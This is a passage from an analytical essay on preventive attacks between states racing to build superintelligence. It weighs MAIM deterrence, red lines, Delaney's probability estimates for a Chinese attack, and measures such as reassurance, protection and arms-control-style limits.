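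Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a project when it sees a threat rather than waiting to be attacked, so its ability to retaliate doesn't matter. The prospect of sabotage can also deter a rival that would never find out who was responsible. They expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

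This answers the objections about retaliation and attribution, but it makes the lack of a red line a bigger problem. A state that sabotages an unfinished project is acting on a forecast, not on something that has already happened, as it would be if it were retaliating.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion is a usable red line, because most projections put superintelligence months to years after the recursion starts, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and laws that require people to act "reasonably" still restrain them. But they accept that "AGI" means too little to work as a threshold that shapes a rival's behaviour, which counts against Stokes's choice of it as the trigger.

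Mueller's chapter gives them some support. He warns that a rival can safely go right up to an explicit red line, when a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. But their comparisons have limits. Everyone knows when a cyberattack has blacked out a city, even if nobody knows what the response will be, and courts can hear evidence and decide what was reasonable. But two governments might disagree about whether a recursion had even begun, and no court could settle it. A vague line can make a rival cautious, but it doesn't help the government that drew it decide when to attack.

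David Abecassis objects to the recursion line for a different reason. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting work on superintelligence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that waiting for a recursion means waiting until the last possible moment. A company might be using an AI for ordinary software development, and its government might be able to quickly turn it into a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

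Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something that it can detect only through inspections. Ordinary spying partly solves this problem because it can give a state enough evidence to start making demands. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on spying and on talks that would make the red lines clearer over time.

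Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments could monitor such a line more easily, but enforcing it would also stop or delay much harmless and useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines if a recursion proves too fast, but they think enforcing those lines would require inspections.

Nobody in this dispute proposes drawing the line at submarine tracking or missile defence. Abecassis notes that an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names three critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A cyberattack could disable nuclear command, but the list as a whole fits a government that fears general dominance or dangerous AI better than one that fears for its deterrent. But this is weak evidence about motive, because people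 who cared only about the deterrent might also draw the line early if they expected signs of a military threat to come too late.

### What would the attack hit?

A government that fears for its deterrent has targets other than the AI project. It could attack the sensors, satellites or interceptors that threaten its weapons. It could also leave the rival alone, clear hostile code out of its own network, and move or hide its weapons, as Fearon recommends. Decoy launchers are useful no matter how the rival locates the real ones, and the government can build them without knowing what is happening inside a foreign laboratory.

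Attacking military systems would probably harm fewer civilians than bombing a data centre, but it could be more dangerous, because a rival that suddenly lost satellites or undersea sensors might think a nuclear attack had begun and fire first. Strengthening the state's own forces would usually carry less risk.

If a government fears general dominance, its main target is its rival's AI industry, because the threat comes from everything the rival can do with AI rather than from a single sensor or satellite. Mueller notes that such an industry offers an attacker many targets. Having so many targets makes the industry hard to defend, but also hard to disable.

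In America, most of these targets belong to private companies. Rehman warns that vital people and equipment are outside secure government sites, and that the American government has not said which companies are off limits or whether its nuclear umbrella covers any of their computers. An attacker might wrongly conclude that the government would tolerate an attack on a company more readily than one on a military base.

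Automated research would also make it harder to choose a target. Automated researchers and customer-service chatbots are both copies of models running on chips, so one data centre could run both and shift its chips from one job to the other overnight. A government that wanted to stop a recursion but spare consumer services might not know which data centres to attack.

The state could also steal the model. In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a proponent of MAIM says theft is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. A government that feared falling behind might gain more from stealing the model than from destroying a data centre. Theft would do less for a government that feared for its nuclear deterrent, because the rival could keep using its own copy to look for submarines. The stolen copy might still help the government design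 countermeasures.

### Covert or overt?

A government that acts years before the feared loss can settle for a covert attack that only slows its rival, and can try again if the attack fails. This suits a government that fears a rival's dominance, since a year's delay may be enough for it to catch up. But Mueller points out that attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides progressed more slowly, but he has yet to see sabotage, or even open strikes, stop AI development altogether. He admits the sample is small.

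Secrecy also makes an attack a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if other communication fails, early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But the rival won't learn this if its engineers mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. The attacker can avoid that by making clear who did it and why, but it then gives up much of the protection that secrecy offered.

A government that expects its rival to gain a disarming capability within months benefits less from a small delay. It needs an attack that has a large effect, and it needs to know quickly whether the attack worked. Both needs favour overt force. An attack motivated by fear of losing the nuclear deterrent could therefore be more violent, and it would come when both sides were already worried about their nuclear weapons. The same government might choose covert sabotage if it acted years earlier, on general warning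 signs.

A government that fears a rival will lose control of its AI would watch for research with little human supervision. How carefully a laboratory works is even harder to judge from abroad than how much computing power it has.

| Motive | Warning sign | Timing | Likely target | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the nuclear deterrent | Submarine tracking, large-scale missile defence, intrusion into nuclear command | Late, often after AI has done its part of the work | The threatening military systems; the AI project if the state acts early. Strengthening its own forces is an alternative to attack | Taking a partial or temporary capability for a disarming one, or missing one that leaves no visible trace |
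| Wider dominance | Growing computing power, automated AI research, a widening lead | Early, with no sharp line | The AI project: chips, data centres, power supplies, researchers or models | Taking commercial growth for a bid for dominance, or missing a better algorithm |
| A rival losing control of its AI | Automated research with little human supervision, weak safeguards | As research becomes automated, perhaps with little warning | The most careless project, even if it is not the most advanced | Misjudging a laboratory's safeguards from outside |

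## How likely is an attack under each motive, and what would make it less likely?

In a RAND paper later published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios for preventive military action over AGI and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Oscar Delaney of IAPS is more worried. His figures imply a 42% chance that China would seriously damage an American effort to build superintelligence.

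### What raises the odds

In *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in Burdette and Demelash's framework: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The illustrative rule uses all four.

A large and lasting shift in power raises L, the feared loss, and confidence that the shift is coming raises q. A lagging state has less reason to fight if AGI spreads slowly. Clark concludes that the risk of war depends largely on whether national leaders believe in very powerful AI.

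In the rule, s stands for how well an attack would work. Burdette and Demelash warn against letting AGI depend on a few vulnerable sites, because one enormous data centre is a more tempting target than fifty smaller ones with spare capacity.

What an attacker stands to lose from a given attack (r, N and c) is much the same whatever it fears. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent this without causing a general war. A government with working nuclear missiles is not at anyone's mercy in that sense, so this extreme case looks more like fear of disarmament than fear of a rival's economy.

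The fourth variable lowers r because leaders who expect a war anyway see little extra risk in starting one now. Burdette and Demelash also count excessive coercive demands as conflict, so leaders who fear a rival's dominance can think conflict inevitable even if they don't expect an invasion.

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring both explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first to build it. This doesn't show which of the two fears is more dangerous, because a "decisive" military advantage could mean a disarming strike or the ability to win every conventional war while both sides' nuclear-armed submarines stay hidden. But it suggests that looking for a single motive may be a mistake. A lagging state could still hope to trade with a rival that had only faster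 growth, and a rival with only a new weapon might lose its edge in a few years. A rival with both could keep its edge, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear. If the risk of attack peaks only when leaders hold both beliefs, removing either one should reduce it.

They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One possible reason is that a state with AGI might have less to fear from retaliation, if AGI is as powerful as its leaders believe. Its motive would be fear of losing its dominance, or of what a second AGI power might later do to it. But the nearest precedent counts against this finding, since the United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse without attacking.

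### Delaney's estimate for China

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims. The probabilities for the second and third assume that the claims before them are true.

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will respond with sabotage or force that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
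3. The United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will hold in roughly the way its proponents describe. The third claim is about Washington's response, so the chance of an attack is the product of the first two, 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. In about 17% of all cases (0.42 × 0.4), China attacks and the United States does not yield, and these cases are the most likely to end in nuclear war.

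An "attack" here may mean only hacking. Delaney's list of possible actions starts with cyberattacks on training runs, then covert sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. It then moves to assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear explosions high above America that would wreck electronics across much of the country. He thinks each step is much less likely than the ones before it, so most of the 42% is deniable sabotage. Burdette and Demelash were asking about war, so they and Delaney could both be right. The 42% leaves out attacks that fail or cause a shorter delay, so the chance that China attempts an attack is higher.

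The claims are also less independent than multiplying their probabilities implies. Delaney treats them as largely separate, but he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate forcefully. Anyone who doubts the third claim should therefore assign a lower probability to the second as well.

The first claim covers both fears, because Delaney's idea of disempowerment includes the loss of great-power status. His main reason for doubting the claim is that nuclear deterrence is hard to overcome. He imagines swarms of tiny drones setting off small explosions to block missile launchers, and thinks dozens of warheads might still be left. He still puts the claim at 70%, so he must think either that China could expect to lose its great-power status even with its deterrent intact, or that it would overestimate the threat to its missiles.

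The second claim also depends on motive, because a government that expects a worse loss will risk a more dangerous attack. The third depends much less on motive. Delaney bases it mainly on how badly Americans would want to avoid a nuclear war and on whether China would limit its own AI in return.

Suppose Beijing were certain that its nuclear weapons would survive and reach their targets. The lower two rows of this table are a reworking that uses figures invented for illustration, not Delaney's figures.

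| Case | China expects disempowerment | China then attacks | Chance of attack | Attack, and the US yields (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 70% | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Deterrent certain, leaders still fear domination | 60% | 55% | 33% | 20% |
| Deterrent certain, leaders mostly reassured | 30% | 40% | 12% | 7% |

In the middle row, Chinese leaders think nuclear weapons do little to prevent subversion or economic eclipse, so knowing that their missiles are safe hardly reassures them. In the bottom row, they agree with Fearon that a country that can retaliate can live with a stronger rival. Ruling out disarmament removes 9 of the 42 percentage points in the middle row and 30 in the bottom row, so on these numbers fear of disarmament is essential to between about a fifth and seven-tenths of the attacks. The share depends on what Chinese leaders think their deterrent protects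 them from, which outsiders can only guess.

### Why a frightened government might hold back

An attack large enough to succeed might be too dangerous to attempt. Mazarr argues that neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller similarly argues that crippling America's AI industry by force would take more than a few low-casualty raids, and that the American nuclear arsenal may do much to deter anything larger. Smaller attacks are safer but may achieve too little, especially for a government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent.

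Even a damaging attack may only postpone the loss. Delaney notes that the United States might carry on in hardened underground data centres, or spread a training run over many sites. But either option would take time and money, and computing is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to sabotage.

He also mentions a cheaper method, in which China plants hidden faults in American models or just claims to have done so. American commanders might then hesitate to use those models for anything important. This could work especially well against a disarming strike, which requires near-certainty. It would do less to slow an economic boom, since companies can tolerate a chatbot that is occasionally wrong.

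Leaders may also not expect AI to threaten their nuclear deterrent or let a rival dominate them. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. In 2026, Mazarr saw no sign that either government expected a sudden strategic defeat. Disbelief makes an early attack less likely, but it may not last. A government that changed its mind late would have few options left and little time to consider them.

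A state that is behind also has peaceful alternatives, which depend on its motive. If it fears for its deterrent, it can enlarge its arsenal. If it fears a rival's economy, it can copy the rival's advances soon after they appear, by spying if necessary. Mueller points out that sabotage would look counterproductive to a state following that strategy, since it would destroy what the state hoped to steal. He adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether the US government could control and use an AGI that belonged to a private company.

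American export controls and tighter laboratory security make copying harder. Both are meant to protect America's lead, but they also take away a peaceful alternative to attack.

### Why it might attack all the same

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this problem to argue against racing. If China can steal American research, the United States gains no lasting lead, but if China can't, it has a stronger reason to use force.

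They start from what supporters of an American race already assume: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that such an advantage must undermine nuclear deterrence to be decisive, so the lagging state fears being disarmed almost by definition.

Full-scale nuclear war would be about as bad for the lagging state as losing the race, so Katzke and Futerman think it might consider a limited attack instead, such as a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a few tactical nuclear weapons. The United States would also want to avoid nuclear war, so it might not retaliate. If a limited attack could erase the American lead, the lagging state might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, though it would be preventive.

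They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and each has a flaw.

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and America would have no reason to.
- America might hide its progress. But a project that size needs so much electricity, equipment and staff that China would probably notice.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning. But the race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

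The argument is conditional because Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage without arguing for it. If Fearon is right that deterrents will survive, the case for attack is much weaker, and so is the case for racing. Katzke and Futerman also cite a simulation game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence because the game is about "radically transformative" AI, so its premise already includes one of the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous.

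Rendall and colleagues have a similar worry, but they don't assume that deterrence will fail. They argue that even groundless fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis, and that the most likely place for a crisis is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would make a confrontation there more likely to turn into war. Delaney thinks attacks on AI sites in America would seem far less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. The r in the rule would then be small, because the attacker would already be at war. A state whose fear was too weak to make it start a war might therefore still attack data centres during a war that began over something else.

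### Calming the fear of disarmament

A lagging state can do a good deal to protect its own deterrent, and its rival can help by not threatening it. Katzke and Futerman cite a joint statement of June 1990 in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentives for a first strike by giving priority to "highly survivable" nuclear forces. Chinese strategists have a related idea, asymmetric strategic stability, under which China accepts a smaller arsenal as long as both sides remain vulnerable.

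For AI, the equivalent might be a cap on interceptors in orbit, or a promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks and submarine patrol areas. Governments have accepted such limits before: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences for thirty years, until the United States withdrew. Governments could use satellites and radar to verify a cap on interceptors fairly well. A promise not to use AI to search for submarines would be much harder to check, because the search might need only software and existing sensors.

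In the illustrative rule, these measures lower q but don't change the chance of economic eclipse. If they cut the perceived chance of losing the deterrent from 30% to 15%, that chance falls below the 17.5% threshold, and fear of losing the deterrent no longer justifies an attack on its own.

Protecting one deterrent can weaken confidence in another. If China calms its fears by building several hundred more warheads, American planners may ask for more interceptors, which would revive those fears. Limits on missile defence also require the United States to choose to remain vulnerable to attack, and it has enemies other than China.

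### Making a rival's lead bearable

Fear of dominance calls for making the future without an attack look better to the potential attacker. Mueller's term for this is *reassure and reward*, one of his three approaches to averting preventive attacks. American and Chinese companies might develop some AI together or exchange technology, and governments might make their projects more transparent. Even a group of countries that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little, if America's partners seemed likely to restrain it.

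Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. A yearly supply of chips or cheap access to the best models would do this better than a single payment. In the rule, rewards lower L. If they halve the loss from economic eclipse from 20 to 10, the threshold doubles from 70% to 140%, so even certain eclipse would not justify the attack. But he admits that it is ambitious at present to hope Beijing will welcome American leadership in AI. He expects reassurance to work better on other countries.

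Money would not satisfy a ruling party that expected to be overthrown. Delaney suggests that the United States could write rules for its AI systems that forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a new AI without that safeguard. The advantage is that the promise would no longer depend on who was president. But the United States would have to give AI systems a veto over its own foreign policy, and China would have to believe that nobody could remove the rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

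He also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state get its way, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so while losing almost nothing. If some Chinese missiles could still reach American cities, overthrowing the Party would be dangerous even for a far stronger America. That danger makes an American promise to leave China alone easier to believe. Survivable nuclear forces therefore partly substitute for a guarantee of sovereignty, at least against open attempts at regime change.

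Careless talk about AI undermines all of this. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and wrote of an "eternal 1991". That phrase would alarm the Chinese Communist Party, because 1991 was the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell the military and coercive potential of AGI. He concedes that the American government has little influence over such talk compared with companies that make bold predictions to attract investors.

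Clark describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they convince leaders that AI will be immensely powerful, they may make preventive attacks more likely, but if they keep quiet, they leave those leaders unprepared. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which complacency about superintelligence may reduce the risk of preventive war but also leads states to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

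### Letting rivals see inside

A government that fears domination also needs to know how far ahead its rival is. Katzke and Futerman model the choice to race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

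With those payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. This result depends heavily on the assumption that even winning the race alone would be a poor outcome, because of the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of tyranny at home. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50%. If it were worth more than 10, each state would want to race however much it trusted the other.

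Inspections could supply that trust. Katzke and Futerman think they would work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. But Vaynman and Volpe think civilian and military AI are almost indistinguishable, which makes this doubtful. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that dangers which build up over time, such as misuse, could create conditions for cooperation.

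Openness also helps an attacker. Inspectors could learn which computers are important and where to bomb them, and Mueller warns that sharing technology can reduce hostility while increasing a rival's ability to attack. Sharing could also reassure one country while making the other afraid. An AI given to China to reassure it about its economy might help it look for American submarines. If shared models reached a careless developer, the risk of an uncontrolled AI would grow.

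### Making an attack fail or cost too much

Mueller's other two approaches aim to prevent or defeat an attack, whatever its motive. *Protect and preempt* means hiding, hardening and duplicating AI facilities so that an attack is unlikely to succeed. It can also mean striking the attacker's forces first, which would confirm the rival's worst fears. *Threaten and respond* means promising to retaliate.

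Protection can raise the thresholds for an attack. If a government disperses its data centres and cuts an attack's chance of success from 50% to 20%, the threshold for an attack to save the deterrent rises from 17.5% to about 44%, and an attack to prevent economic eclipse is never worthwhile. But the work takes years, and the rival can watch it happen. If the rival's leaders put the chance of losing their deterrent at 30%, they would gain by attacking before the work was finished and lose by attacking afterwards. A hardening programme could therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, unless the government also reduced the rival's fear.

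Protection conflicts with reassurance too. Mueller observes that a state cannot make its AI industry as safe as possible and also leave it exposed to show good faith. Delaney's policy advice reflects the same conflict. People who want MAIM to work should favour remote data centres that a rival can sabotage without killing many people, and cybersecurity short of the highest level. Those who want America to race ahead should favour hardened sites and a firm commitment to severe retaliation. Mueller also mentions putting facilities near civilians, rather than in remote areas, to deter a strike by making escalation look more likely.

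Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind, because if each side destroys the other's data centres, the trailing state gains relative to its rival. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who would happily trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The threatened punishment therefore has to be worse than losing data centres, but the harsher it is, the less credible it becomes as a response to minor sabotage that nobody has admitted to.

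Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mostly on protection. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster whoever is ahead, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The countermeasures could threaten rivals, depending on what America builds, though resilience would not. Better drone defences would ease American fear of conventional defeat without endangering anyone's deterrent, but China's leaders would see a large missile shield as preparation for a disarming strike.

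Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, watch foreign AI closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for all kinds of AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation, and that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike official policy. He wants each country to be certain it could retaliate, with a range of tools, if its AI were attacked.

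This proposal covers more of the fears than any other here. Investment and resilience address the fear of dominance, and assured retaliation partly eases the fear of attack. The proposal barely covers submarines and missile defences, because Mazarr thinks superweapons that could disarm a nuclear power are not a great danger. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. If so, few governments would be tempted to attack. If superintelligence came suddenly, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. Mazarr says his strategy has "shock absorbers" for that case, but these are mostly the same pledges, intelligence and resilience.

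Some measures ease one fear without making another much worse. Mueller highlights the ability to trace cyberattacks, which makes secret sabotage riskier without threatening anyone's missiles. Many kinds of spare capacity qualify too, although companies may resist paying for them. Mueller also recommends that Washington and Beijing keep talking about shared risks. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if every other kind of agreement failed, and it would make whoever finished first more likely to know how to control the AI they had built.
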